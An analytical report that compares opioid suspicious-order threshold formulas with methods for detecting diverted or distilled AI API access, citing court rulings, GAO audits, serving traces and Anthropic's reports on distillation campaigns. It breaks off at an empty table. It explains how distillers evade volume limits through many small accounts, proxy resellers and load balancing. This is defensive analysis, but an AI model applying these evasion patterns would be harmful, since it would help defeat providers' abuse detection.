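The methods flagged between a fifth and more than nine-tenths of McKesson's oxycodone when applied to the same shipments. The results also vary by drug. Method B flagged 20.2% of McKesson's oxycodone but 64% of its hydrocodone.

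Methods A and B both start from a pharmacy's highest purchases in a six-month period and differ mainly in what happens after the first flag. Across both drugs and all three companies, Method A flagged about 70 million doses and Method B about 31 million.

The distributors argued that the spread between the methods amounted to "a 400% error rate" and asked the court to exclude Rafalski's testimony. Faber (2022) rejected that argument in *City of Huntington, West Virginia et al v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation*, a ruling issued a week before the judgment. He attributed the spread to the vagueness of the duty to identify suspicious orders and the lack of guidance on how to do it. A rule could flag far too much and still be a permissible way to pick out orders for a closer look. But he excluded Rafalski's opinion that the flagged orders were more likely than not diverted, because no reliable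 method supported it. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of doses that someone might have checked, not estimates of how much was diverted.

### When one flag taints every later order

Method A gives such high figures because it flags everything a pharmacy bought after its first flagged order. Rafalski held that one suspicious order put the whole account under suspicion until somebody investigated. He looked for records of the distributors' investigations, did not find enough to dispel his suspicions, and therefore assumed that they had never cleared any flagged order.

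The assumption has some merit as an argument about a distributor's duty, because a company that finds an order suspicious and never looks into it has no good reason to trust the next one. But it makes the count nearly useless as a measure of suspicious buying. Another expert witness, Peter Boberg, calculated that 96% of the orders flagged by Method A were flagged only because of an earlier flag. Method B has a similar problem. It fixes each pharmacy's cap at its highest month in the first six months of data and never raises it, however much demand grows. According to Boberg, that fixed cap alone accounted for 89% of the orders Method B flagged.

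Without these assumptions, the two methods would probably give similar results. Method A flagged nearly 90% of all doses, and 4% of that is a little under 4% of all doses. Method B flagged about 40%, and 11% of that is a little over 4%. These estimates are rough because Boberg counted orders and McCann's percentages are of doses, but they suggest that the basic rule, a comparison with the past six months, would have flagged around one dose in 25.

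Method A would also soon flag an honest pharmacy, since by chance alone its monthly purchases would exceed their previous six-month high about one month in seven. The pharmacy has a 93% chance of exceeding that high at least once within a year of the first comparison. Method A would then flag all its later purchases, so over a decade or more of data, the method would flag most of what almost any pharmacy bought.

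Faber also found the methods unconvincing for several other reasons. Rafalski had not examined any of the flagged orders before he wrote his report. He did not know how many the distributors had investigated and cleared, or how many had met legitimate medical needs. He said he would not use Methods C to F himself. It was also unclear whether McCann had applied the assumption about later orders to those methods. Rafalski preferred Method A, which none of the three distributors had used. It resembled the Masters system, but Masters' program analyzed orders, while McCann had to use shipments, which exclude any orders a distributor refused to fill.

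Rafalski could not name any customer of the three distributors that was diverting drugs. The trial evidence linked only one pharmacy in the area to diversion, A-Plus Care Pharmacy, which local police shut down in 2014. None of the three distributors had supplied it. So nobody could test the six methods against known cases, and their precision is unknown.

The evidence that the distributors did investigate has gaps too. Federal law does not say how long they must keep their files, and Rafalski admitted he could not tell whether the missing files had never existed or had been thrown away. Faber relied heavily on testimony from the companies' employees. Keenan criticised him for not addressing much of the documentary evidence about raised limits, although she did not say he had misjudged Rafalski's formulas.

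### The same assumption in San Francisco

Plaintiffs in a San Francisco opioid suit made the same kind of assumption, and their trial exhibits give their own calculations with and without it. In *Red Flag Calculations for Impact Analysis*, the "non-recurrent" figures count only what a test flags directly, and the "recurrent" figures also count what came afterwards. Volume is in morphine milligram equivalents, which put opioids of different strengths on one scale.

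For distributors, the flagged share of opioid volume between 1996 and 2020 was 26.4% without the assumption and 89.6% with it. The yearly figures show how the two measures drift apart:

| Year | Flagged directly | Flagged directly or after an earlier flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 7.7% | 71.9% |
| 2008 | 19.2% | 90.0% |
| 2010 | 34.2% | 92.6% |
| 2012 | 32.0% | 93.8% |
| 2014 | 6.9% | 96.6% |

Between 2012 and 2014, the share that the tests flagged directly fell by more than three-quarters, while the other measure kept rising. The 2014 figures cover little volume, because the defendant distributors accounted for under 2% of the opioids in the data that year. Once most customers have a past flag, the other measure can hardly fall, even if their current orders are ordinary.

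The effect on prescriptions was similar. The pharmacies in the suit filled about 2.5 million opioid prescriptions between 2006 and 2020. The plaintiffs' tests flagged 58% of them directly and 99% with the assumption. When 99% of prescriptions are flagged, precision is practically the same as the base rate, so a flag gives almost no information about any one prescription.

*Summary of Dispensing Red Flag Analysis*, an exhibit on 12 Walgreens stores, breaks the figures down by test. One test flagged 7.0% of opioid prescriptions directly and 94.0% with the assumption. Even without the assumption, the tests together flagged two-thirds of all prescriptions in the data, although most tests individually flagged less than 15%. A company that reviews anything with at least one red flag can therefore end up reviewing most of its business.

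Flagging all of a buyer's orders after the first flagged one also makes the choice of multiplier much less important. *Actavis/Watson Flagging Algorithm* applies several rules to the shipments of two opioid manufacturers between 2006 and 2012. For Watson, one rule flagged any order above 1.5 times the average daily order of the past year, any order that took the month's total above 1.5 times the monthly average, and all later orders from the same buyer. It flagged 88.0% of the doses. Doubling the multiplier to 3 reduced the share only to 76.9%. A higher limit normally flags many fewer orders, but here a buyer had to exceed it only once in seven years for all its later orders to be flagged.

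### When the baseline itself is too high

The distributors' main reply was that pharmacies ordered more opioids because doctors prescribed more. Faber accepted this. From the 1990s, doctors increasingly used opioids for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, with official encouragement. In 1997 the West Virginia Board of Medicine told doctors that they need not fear discipline for prescribing even large doses, provided they documented it fully. In 2001 the body that accredits US hospitals called pain the "fifth vital sign", to be recorded along with temperature and pulse. That year the DEA and 21 health organisations said in a joint statement that pain should be treated aggressively. The national supply of prescription opioids quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. Keenan agreed that doctors prescribing in good faith were a major factor.

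This is a strong objection to a fixed limit such as Method B's. If legitimate demand is growing at every pharmacy, a cap based on each pharmacy's first six months will eventually flag them all. However, the same growth also weakens limits based on an average, because the average rises too.

Suppose the average pharmacy bought 5,000 doses a month in 1999 and its purchases grew in line with the national supply, to 20,000 in 2010. A limit of three times the average would have risen from 15,000 to 60,000, so a pharmacy buying 50,000 doses a month in 2010 would pass, even though that was ten times the 1999 average. The fixed limit of 8,000 that McKesson used for less than a year would have flagged the average pharmacy every month in 2010. A limit based on a pharmacy's own recent purchases would have missed the trend, because quadrupling in 11 years means growing by only about 13% a year.

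Which of these results is right depends on how much of the increase in prescribing was good medicine, and purchase records don't show that. If much of the extra prescribing was harmful, a national average includes that harm in what counts as normal. A local average could be worse in a place like West Virginia, which both sides in the case agreed was "ground zero" for the opioid epidemic.

Some of the growth was much more concentrated than a general change in medical opinion would suggest. Lacey Keller, a data analyst who testified for the plaintiffs, found that the top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of opioid doses in a given year. One doctor prescribed over 14 million doses between 1997 and 2017, and another more than 10 million between 1997 and 2012. Both lost their licences. Keller testified that the distributors had access to dispensing data that would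 have identified such doctors, and the distributors did not dispute this. They could therefore have checked who wrote the prescriptions as well as how much each pharmacy bought.

Distributors also need to be careful with local explanations for high orders when local doctors may be part of the problem. In August 2012 a Cardinal investigator visited the Medicine Shoppe, a Huntington pharmacy whose oxycodone purchases had increased. The investigator reported that doctors in the area preferred the 15 mg and 30 mg strengths, and that many pain patients were coal miners and truck drivers with work injuries. Both explanations are plausible, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that this pharmacy was diverting drugs. But a preference for certain strengths can also be a red flag, and a distributor cannot tell whether it is innocent without knowing something about the doctors.

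### What the DEA did with the data

Even a good flag does little unless somebody acts on it. *Drug Control* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the DEA used its data. Companies reported more than 72 million transactions a year to the DEA's ARCOS database, but most had to report only once a quarter, after the drugs had shipped. The DEA used the database mainly to support investigations already under way, and its field offices made about 800 requests for analysis in 2018.

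The DEA also looked for unusually large buyers and sellers, and every quarter it used an algorithm to compare an area's drug purchases with its population. But it did not describe any regular automated searches for transactions that might indicate diversion. GAO suggested several, including a search for areas where drug orders were rising but prescriptions were not. That search would help distinguish diversion from a general rise in prescribing, though it would miss drugs dispensed on a corrupt doctor's prescription.

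The DEA had received at least 1.5 million suspicious-order reports electronically since 2014, and others had gone to its field offices, some of which kept them on paper. Officials told GAO that they rarely used the reports to find new leads. GAO interviewed eight of the DEA's 23 field divisions, which were not a representative sample. A report had been the main reason for opening a criminal investigation in the past year in only two of the eight, once in one division and between one and three times in the other. A third division recalled two convictions in cases that had begun with a report. Six of the eight consulted the reports during routine inspections of companies.

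The DEA did not follow up most of the more than a million reports, so nobody knows how many concerned real diversion, and the small number of investigations does not show that precision was low. The officials' complaints are more informative. They objected to reports that gave no reason, and also said that reports based on fixed thresholds were often not actionable. One division described one company's reports as "spot on" and always worth following up, because the company investigated after an order was flagged, visiting the customer and including detailed evidence in its report.

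The DEA's online database now requires a company to give a reason for each report, but the company can choose from four: large size, unusual frequency, unusual pattern or "other". Any further explanation is optional and limited to 200 characters. A company can therefore still report little more than that an order crossed its threshold.

GAO also found that the DEA had no way to tell whether any of this reduced diversion. The agency counted fines, completed investigations and outreach events, but did not measure their effect on the quantity of opioids sold improperly. It also did not record whether a case had started with a suspicious-order report. GAO recommended that the DEA set measurable targets for results, and the agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

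National trends cannot fill that gap. Opioid prescribing peaked between about 2010 and 2012, around the time Cardinal and McKesson tightened their programmes, but medical opinion about opioids was also changing, so prescribing might have fallen without any thresholds.

### The cost to patients

A limit on a pharmacy's purchases can also stop patients from getting medicine they need. Under McKesson's 2008 programme, once a pharmacy reached its monthly limit for a drug, the company blocked all further orders of it until the next month. McKesson could not release a blocked order later, even if the pharmacy had a good explanation. The pharmacy could ask for a higher limit, but backlogs delayed some requests until the following month. A patient who arrived with a valid prescription in the last week of the month might have had to wait or find another pharmacy.

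*Prescription Drugs* (GAO, 2015) reports a survey of distributors and pharmacies. Over half of distributors had placed stricter limits on customers' orders, and most of these said the DEA's enforcement actions had influenced them to a great extent. Of the individual pharmacies that answered the question, 52 of 84 said stricter limits had greatly or moderately reduced their ability to supply patients with legitimate needs, as did 18 of 29 head offices of pharmacy chains. The survey covered all controlled drugs, including stimulants for ADHD as well as opioids for pain.

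These answers suggest that the problem was common, but they come from businesses that lose sales when a distributor limits their orders, and they don't show how many patients went without treatment. Distributors also had a reason to set limits too low, since the DEA could punish them for supplying a pharmacy that diverted drugs, while refusing an honest pharmacy mostly harmed the pharmacy and its patients.

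The harm is especially perverse for buprenorphine, because the drug treats the addiction that opioid controls are meant to prevent. Kazerouni, Irwin, Levander and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacy-related buprenorphine access barriers*, telephoned 921 pharmacies in counties with many overdose deaths, and about one in five said they would not dispense it. Distributors' limits are only one possible reason. Some pharmacists are wary of the patients or of attracting the DEA's attention, and others see too little demand to stock the drug, so the study cannot show how many pharmacies would have dispensed buprenorphine if their distributors had let them buy more.

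## What would the drug formulas flag in API traffic?

A threshold works best when legitimate customers buy similar amounts and those amounts change slowly. Pharmacies roughly fit this, because their demand depends on the patients who live or work nearby. AI companies' customers vary much more in size, and many grow several-fold within a year.

The evidence on this demand comes from company filings and from traces, which are logs of the requests a computing service has handled. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service over four months. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) released a trace of 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 anonymised users sent to another platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Both studies were meant to help engineers plan computing capacity, not to test a suspicious-order rule, so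 anyone who wants to know how the drug formulas would behave on API traffic has to calculate it.

These data also mix honest customers with those who divert access. Anthropic's IPO prospectus attributes 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke its policies or terms, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If that is about right, most demand is legitimate, though the company may not know of every violation.

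### Fast growth and a customer's own past

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, and most of it came from token consumption, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Steady growth at that pace would be about 23% a month. Some of that growth came from new customers, so net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then, is a better guide to individual accounts. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts it at approximately 900%. Existing customers were therefore spending about nine times as much as a year before, which is equivalent to 20% growth a month. Customers who spend more count for more in this figure, so it mostly describes the larger accounts, and a typical small customer's spending may have grown much more slowly.

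The larger API accounts therefore grew more in a month than the national supply of prescription opioids did in an average year between 1999 and 2010.

The Masters rule flags any month whose total is higher than each of the past six, so it would flag a steadily growing customer every month, whether usage grows by 1% a month or doubles.

Rules based on an average leave more room. Suppose a customer's usage is multiplied by *g* every month, so that *g* is 1.2 for growth of 20%. If this month's usage is *u*, last month's was *u*/*g*, the month before that *u*/*g*², and so on. The average over the past *n* months is

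average = (*u* ÷ *n*) × (1/*g* + 1/*g*² + … + 1/*g*ⁿ).

A rule with multiplier *k* flags the customer when *u* is more than *k* times this average. The customer's size cancels out, which leaves

1/*g* + 1/*g*² + … + 1/*g*ⁿ < *n* ÷ *k*.

AmerisourceBergen's rule used three times a four-month average, so the right-hand side is 4/3. The sum falls below that only when *g* is more than about 1.65, so the rule flags customers growing by more than about 65% a month. With three times a twelve-month average, the right-hand side is 4, and the rule flags customers growing by more than about 23% a month. The longer window is stricter because its average includes earlier months, when the account was much smaller.

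The table gives this month's usage as a multiple of each baseline. The Masters rule flags anything above 1, and the other two flag anything above 3.

| Growth per month | Growth over a year | Multiple of six-month maximum | Multiple of four-month average | Multiple of twelve-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8-fold | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 3.1-fold | 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 8.9-fold | 1.20 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
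| 30% | 23-fold | 1.30 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 583-fold | 1.70 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

An account growing by 20% a month is already at 2.7 times its twelve-month average, so a month just over 11% above its trend would cross the limit. An account with flat usage of 100 million tokens a month could start reselling another 200 million without crossing it, and the added usage would then raise the limit. The twelve-month rule therefore leaves more room for diversion in flat accounts than for normal variation in honest, fast-growing ones.

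The number of flags would also depend on how fast the market was growing. According to Sacra's summary of the filings, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by about 47% in the next quarter, or roughly 35% and 14% a month. An account that grew at the same rate would have been over the twelve-month limit throughout the spring. By September, its average would probably have caught up enough to put it back under the limit.

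Demand can also shrink. On the platform Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests peaked in late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined. If an account's usage halves after a steady year, a threshold of three times its old average is six times its new usage. A reseller could then take over a large part of the account before the formula flagged it.

McKesson's fixed trigger would avoid these shifting baselines, but honest customers would soon exceed it. If usage grew nine-fold a year, an account using a ninth of the limit today would reach it in twelve months.

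Many large accounts have little relevant history. Anthropic (2025) reported that its number of customers with more than $100,000 in annual run-rate revenue had grown nearly seven-fold in a year. So a year earlier, about six in seven of those accounts either did not exist or were below $100,000. A fast-growing reseller's account would grow much like a successful start-up's.

### Unequal customers and peer limits

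Comparing customers with their peers removes the growth they share. If every account doubles its usage, the average doubles too, and the same accounts stay above the limit. But a few customers account for most of the usage, which is a problem for this method.

In one workload that Xiang and colleagues broke down by client, the 29 largest of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. The average client sent about 0.04% of them, so a limit of three times the average would be 0.12%. The 29 largest averaged 3.1% each, about 25 times the limit. At least 86% of all requests would come from flagged clients. The average client among the other 2,383 could send almost 30 times as many requests before exceeding the limit. In another workload, for a reasoning model, 10 of 25,913 clients sent half the requests.

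Anthropic's customers are similarly unequal in how much they spend. According to Sacra's summary of the filings, more than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers, presumably mostly individual subscribers, contributed the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

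The limit then depends almost entirely on who counts as a peer. Average revenue across all 40 million customers was about $880 each, so a limit of three times the average is about $2,600 a year. That is only slightly more than a subscriber on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan pays, and all 11,900 large customers would exceed it. If the comparison covers only the large customers, the average is $2.2 million and the limit is $6.6 million, about 2,500 times higher. By comparison, the highest limit that the five drug rules gave for one pharmacy was less than five times the lowest.

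Even the comparison among large customers would miss a lot. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year and 250 pay $10 million or more. A limit of $6.6 million would therefore flag between 250 and 2,000 customers, but an account spending $150,000 could grow 44-fold without crossing it. Without the five largest customers, the limit would be at most about $4.5 million.

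### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how much of this comes from inequality alone. Suppose customers' usage follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. About two-thirds of customers then lie within a factor of *e*^σ of the median. That factor is 1.6 when σ is 0.5 and 7.4 when σ is 2.

If the median customer uses *m* tokens, the mean is *m* × *e*^(σ²/2), because a few very large customers pull it up. A limit of three times the mean is therefore 3*m* × *e*^(σ²/2). Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*,

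share of customers flagged = 1 − Φ(σ/2 + ln 3 ÷ σ)

share of volume flagged = Φ(σ/2 − ln 3 ÷ σ).

| Spread σ | Customers flagged | Volume flagged | How far a median customer could grow unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 3.4-fold |
| 1 | 5.5% | 27% | 4.9-fold |
| 2 | 6.1% | 67% | 22-fold |
| 3.5 | 2.0% | 92% | 1,370-fold |

The rule works reasonably well when customers have similar usage. It flags fewer than one in a hundred, and a median customer can't do much more than triple its usage without being flagged. When usage varies much more, at σ = 2, the flagged customers account for two-thirds of all traffic, and a median customer can grow 22-fold without being flagged. The rule never flags more than about 7% of customers at any spread, so a provider that looked only at the number of flags might think it was working well.

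A higher multiplier doesn't help much. With a factor of 8, the other value in the DEA manual, the rule would flag 2% of customers at σ = 2, but they would still account for nearly half the volume, and a median customer could grow 59-fold before being flagged.

The last row of the table may be the most realistic. If usage in the two Alibaba workloads were log-normal, its concentration would imply a σ of about 3.5 in one and 3.4 in the other. Both estimates are based on request counts over short periods, so the spread of monthly token use could be smaller.

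All the figures in the table are illustrative. A researcher could replace them with real ones using the trace from Nixon and colleagues, which records the user, time and token count of every request. They would add up each user's tokens by month, apply each drug formula, and count how many users and how much traffic it flags. They could not measure precision, because nobody has labelled the users as honest or diverting. The platform in the trace also hosts models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, whose developers have made them freely available, so barred users have less reason to go through a reseller. An AI company could run a better test on its own records, including the accounts it has already closed for diversion.

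In this model the rule mainly flags the largest customers, which the provider's sales staff probably already know. Violating customers may account for 7% of Anthropic's revenue. If they also account for 7% of usage, and the rule catches all of them at σ = 2, they make up only about a tenth of the flagged volume. The rule also misses small diverters. If the median account uses one million tokens a month, twenty such accounts could each pass on another 21 million, or 420 million in total, without crossing the limit.

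### Bursts and the length of the window

The drug formulas mostly work by the month. A supplier of AI access might want to react faster, because a customer copying a model could collect the model's answers within days. But API traffic is much less regular over short periods.

*FineServe* (2026), a study of requests to many AI models, found that the busiest 5% of seconds in an hour held nearly 9.5% of the traffic for the steadiest group of models and, at times, 15% to 18% for the most irregular group. Requests in those seconds arrived at about two to nearly four times the average rate. Individual customers' traffic is probably even more uneven, because combining many customers' traffic smooths out the peaks.

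Much of this comes from software. Xiang and colleagues attribute bursts in one general-purpose workload to API customers submitting requests in batches. That workload was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but had settled down by Thursday. A role-playing model, which people mostly use through chatbots, had no such bursts on the day the researchers examined. In the trace from Nixon and colleagues, about half of a user's repeat requests to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, too fast for anyone to read an answer and type a new question.

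AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, can also use many tokens in a short time. Sacra describes a search of biological datasets in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. If a laboratory that normally uses 20 million tokens a month ran one such search, its monthly total would be 230 million. All three own-history rules would flag that total, because the Masters limit would be 20 million and three times either average would be 60 million.

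The DEA manual's system reports only repeated excesses, so it would flag neither the laboratory nor a customer who collected millions of answers in one month and then stopped. A provider that reviews usage daily can catch that customer sooner, but it also has to check every legitimate batch job that is large for one day and ordinary for the month.

### Requests, tokens or dollars

A distributor that counts tablets can miss a switch to stronger ones. An API provider has a similar problem when choosing whether to count requests, input tokens, output tokens, or the amount billed.

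The users in the trace from Nixon and colleagues sent 35.8 trillion tokens and received 2.5 trillion, a ratio of 14 to 1. The total therefore mostly reflects the documents, code and earlier conversation in their requests, but distillation depends on the output. If an account with this ratio tripled its output without sending more, its total would rise by only about 13%, so a limit on output tokens would be more likely to flag the change than a limit on total tokens.

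A customer's bill depends on which model produced the tokens as well as how many there were, and prices change over time. Sacra lists output prices of $10 per million tokens for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for its more capable Fable 5.1, so a customer who switches from Sonnet to Fable pays five times as much for the same number of output tokens. That increase could help flag a distiller, who would probably want the best model, but many honest customers would want it too. When prices fall, a limit in dollars lets customers use more tokens before they reach it. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

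A provider could track all these quantities at once, but each one adds another chance of flagging an honest customer. If ten independent measures each flagged 1% of honest customers a month, together they would flag almost 10%.

### Repairs to the baseline

One obvious fix is to calculate the baseline from logarithms of usage. A customer ten times larger than another then counts as one step up the scale, so a few very large customers can no longer pull the average far from the typical customer. The provider could flag anyone more than two standard deviations above the average log. This is a sound way to describe unequal customers, but at σ = 2 the limit is 55 times the median, compared with 22 times under the original rule, and the flagged 2.3% of customers would still account for half the volume.

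Percentiles also stop giant customers from distorting the limit. A provider could review the top 1% of accounts each month, or 119 of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers. The workload is predictable, and the provider can choose a percentage its staff can handle. However, the rule produces 119 flags whether 5 or 500 customers are diverting access. If the provider ranks customers by size, it will also review largely the same accounts every month.

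Ranking by growth would be better for finding accounts that have changed. The provider could compare each account's growth with the typical growth of its peers that month, so that a general rise in usage would not trigger many flags. The rule would also need a minimum volume, because a developer who sends 10 requests one month and 500 the next has grown 50-fold. A patient diverter could avoid being flagged by staying below that minimum.

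### Narrower peer groups

The peer rule worked well in the illustration when σ was 0.5, so a provider might try to sort customers into groups that are roughly that uniform. The overall variance of log usage is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. Reducing σ from 2 to 0.5 within groups means reducing the variance from 4 to 0.25, so the grouping must account for 94% of the overall variance. If σ starts at 3.5, the grouping must account for 98%.

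Grouping customers by size would do this almost automatically, but it would repeat the weakness of Cardinal's early formula, because a customer that grew by reselling access would get a higher limit. Groups based on industry or kind of work are harder to manipulate, if the provider can tell what the work is.

People use Claude for many kinds of work. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of February traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, down from 24% in November. API use appears to be becoming more concentrated. An Anthropic report from January 2026 found that business API customers were focusing more on certain tasks, and the March report describes coding work continuing to move from the chat service into automated API workflows. Anthropic had earlier found that API customers used Claude more for coding and office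 administration than Claude.ai users did.

A growing group of coding customers would at least provide plenty of peers. But the group could include both a coding assistant with a million users and a firm with five programmers, so usage within it could still vary widely. It might be possible to divide the group more finely by customers' declared purposes, if the declarations are true.

Some honest customers also have few peers. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Its traffic combines the work of many unrelated customers, as a secret reseller's would. Nixon and colleagues found a small number of users who sent many requests to an unusually wide range of models. They suggest these users could be automated applications, proxy services, model routers or agents, but the trace does not show which.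 The largest customers are the hardest to compare, because an average means little in a very small peer group.

### Seasons, launches and changes in behaviour

Regular cycles are the easiest to correct for. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. A provider can compare a Monday with previous Mondays, and an hour with the same hour on other days. A monthly limit averages out most of this variation, so the correction is mainly useful for daily or hourly checks.

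New models are harder to handle. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months of the trace, but Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 later became more prominent. A drug distributor computes a separate limit for each drug. If a provider did the same for each model, every customer who adopted a new release would look unusual, because none would have any history with it. Adding up a customer's usage across models avoids this problem, but it can hide a sudden move to the most capable model.

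Customers also switch between suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that contracts let customers reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work to whichever has the better model for a task. An account's usage can therefore jump because its owner has left a competitor.

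A provider could temporarily raise a customer's limit for a product launch or a migration. This would spare honest customers a review, but a reseller could falsely claim a launch to get the same increase. McKesson's "almost automatic" increases show how such exceptions can make a threshold ineffective. The provider would need evidence that the product exists and attracts users, and the higher limit should expire unless the growth proves genuine.

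Traffic patterns may also be more useful than volume for comparing a customer with its own past. Xiang and colleagues looked at four of the largest clients in one workload over 48 hours. The clients' request rates changed a lot, but the burstiness of their traffic was mostly stable, and some also kept steady request and answer lengths. A large client that suddenly starts sending much shorter requests and getting much longer answers may therefore be more unusual than one that starts sending twice as many requests of the same kind. This change could also have an innocent explanation, such as a new product or a redesigned prompt. Like any baseline built from a customer's own history, this one would miss a customer who diverts access from the first day.

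Uniform traffic isn't necessarily suspicious. One of the largest clients in an image workload sent same-sized images in similarly structured requests for a whole day. A program collecting answers for distillation might send similar traffic, but so would a shop describing its catalogue.

### A prompt for review

Academic libraries already have a version of the twelve-month rule. COUNTER is a standard publishers follow when reporting how libraries use electronic journals, books and databases. Under COUNTER's *Abnormal Spikes in Usage*, a month may count as a spike if usage is at least 100 units above three times the previous twelve-month average. A library that averages 10 article downloads a month would need 130 for a spike, while one that averages 10,000 would need 30,100. The extra 100 units prevent false alarms at small libraries and make almost no difference at large ones. An API rule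 could include a similar allowance in tokens, so that a developer trying out a new idea would not trigger a review.

COUNTER says its formula indicates possible abnormal usage, and it has no strict procedure for dealing with spikes. It notes that exceptionally high usage is often genuine, and that a spike should prompt a person to look at the numbers, not cause access to be cut off automatically. This caution matters even more for API customers. It is unusual for a library's usage to triple in a month, but an API customer growing by 23% a month would cross the same limit every month once the allowance became negligible. If the provider automatically suspended that customer, every product built on the account would stop working.

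COUNTER also defines a negative spike as a month with less than 1% of the previous average, if that average was at least 20 units. The drug formulas have no equivalent, although a sudden drop could help expose a reseller who moves customers from one account to another. A collapse in one account followed by a similar rise in a new one would be worth checking, even if the new account stayed below every upper limit. An honest company that reorganises its accounts would produce the same pattern, and one that moves to a competitor would produce only the drop.

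## Which signs have exposed diverted API access so far?

Most published signs of diverted API access either link accounts to one another or come from the requests. Few concern how much a single account used. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which chose the cases it described and rarely explains what first made it suspicious. The evidence also omits campaigns that nobody noticed.

### The February 2026 cases

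In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. More than 13 million came from MiniMax, more than 3.4 million from Moonshot and more than 150,000 from DeepSeek.

The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, spreading work across accounts so that more requests get through and no single account attracts attention. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training data. Others asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and these grades can guide another model's training.

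Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced it by matching request metadata (the technical information that comes with a request) to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked another campaign to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, and the timing fitted the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

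Anthropic also compared IP addresses, the network addresses that requests come from. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic considers three features of prompts typical of distillation: a huge volume concentrated on a few skills, highly repetitive structures, and content that would be especially valuable for training. All three laboratories focused on things Claude does well, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools.

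Repetitive prompts and synchronised timing can alert a provider to a problem. Metadata that matches an employee's profile mostly helps to identify who is responsible once an investigation has begun. Anthropic lists all these signs together, so it is hard to tell which of them would have raised suspicion in the first place.

### About 670 exchanges per account

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Anthropic didn't give dates for the campaigns, but over three months this would be about seven exchanges a day per account. The average user in the trace from Nixon and colleagues sent about 19,400 requests in a year. A few very large users raise that average, but 670 is still modest for a business customer.

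A limit of three times the peer average would flag an account with 670 exchanges only if ordinary accounts averaged fewer than about 220 over the same period. A limit based on the account's own past use would rest on little data, because a fraudulent account may be only weeks old.

Individual accounts also varied widely around the average. If Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, meaning fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Assuming that the laboratories did not share accounts, the other two would then have used at least 23,000, averaging at most about 570 exchanges each. Within each group, a few accounts may have sent tens of thousands of requests while many sent only a handful.

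An account's total usage may also have been higher than these figures. The laboratories bought access from proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The unrelated requests would have increased an account's usage but also made its prompts look more varied.

### From single accounts to groups

The campaigns are easier to spot when a provider adds the accounts together, because one customer sending 13 million requests focused on a few coding skills would be hard to overlook. A provider that has linked accounts through a payment card or an IP address can apply any of the drug formulas to their combined usage, so splitting the work among those accounts no longer helps the distiller.

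Links can be coincidental, though. Suppose that unrelated accounts each have an independent 50% chance of being active in any given hour. The chance that two of them are active in exactly the same hours of a day is 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so roughly 30,000 pairs would match by chance. Over three days, the provider could expect practically no chance matches. But many real customers keep the same office hours and schedule jobs for midnight, so a provider would need a more distinctive pattern than shared hours.

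Honest businesses also have linked accounts. A software agency may open an account for each client, pay for them all with the same card and reuse a prompt across projects. Its accounts would share payment details, infrastructure and prompt structure, as DeepSeek's did. But the agency has no reason to register them under false names. A shared card is therefore better evidence of diversion when the accounts' supposed owners claim to be unconnected.

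### Later campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Anthropic gives enough detail on four of them to estimate how busy the accounts were. The last column assumes that every account was active throughout the period.

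| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
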